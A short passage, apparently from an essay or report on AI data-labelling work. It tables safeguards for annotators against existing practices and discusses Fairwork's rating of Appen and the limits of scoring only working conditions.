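| Dated versions | Makers of medical devices keep a file on each product's development |
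| Dissenting answers kept | Some research projects preserve annotators' original labels |
| Workers know the purpose | Fairwork includes this in its standards, but without paid refusal |
| An overseer who can change the rules | Hospitals and companies have managers with this power, but seldom test how well they use it |
| Outside inspection | Fairwork scores platforms |

The last of these has had some effect on a data-labelling company. Fairwork (2025) gave Appen 4 out of 10 and reports that Appen made 15 changes after working with the project, including changes to how workers can appeal. Inspectors without legal power can therefore get a company to change some of its rules. But Fairwork scores working conditions, so a platform could earn full marks while its clients used gold questions to remove every worker who disagreed with them.
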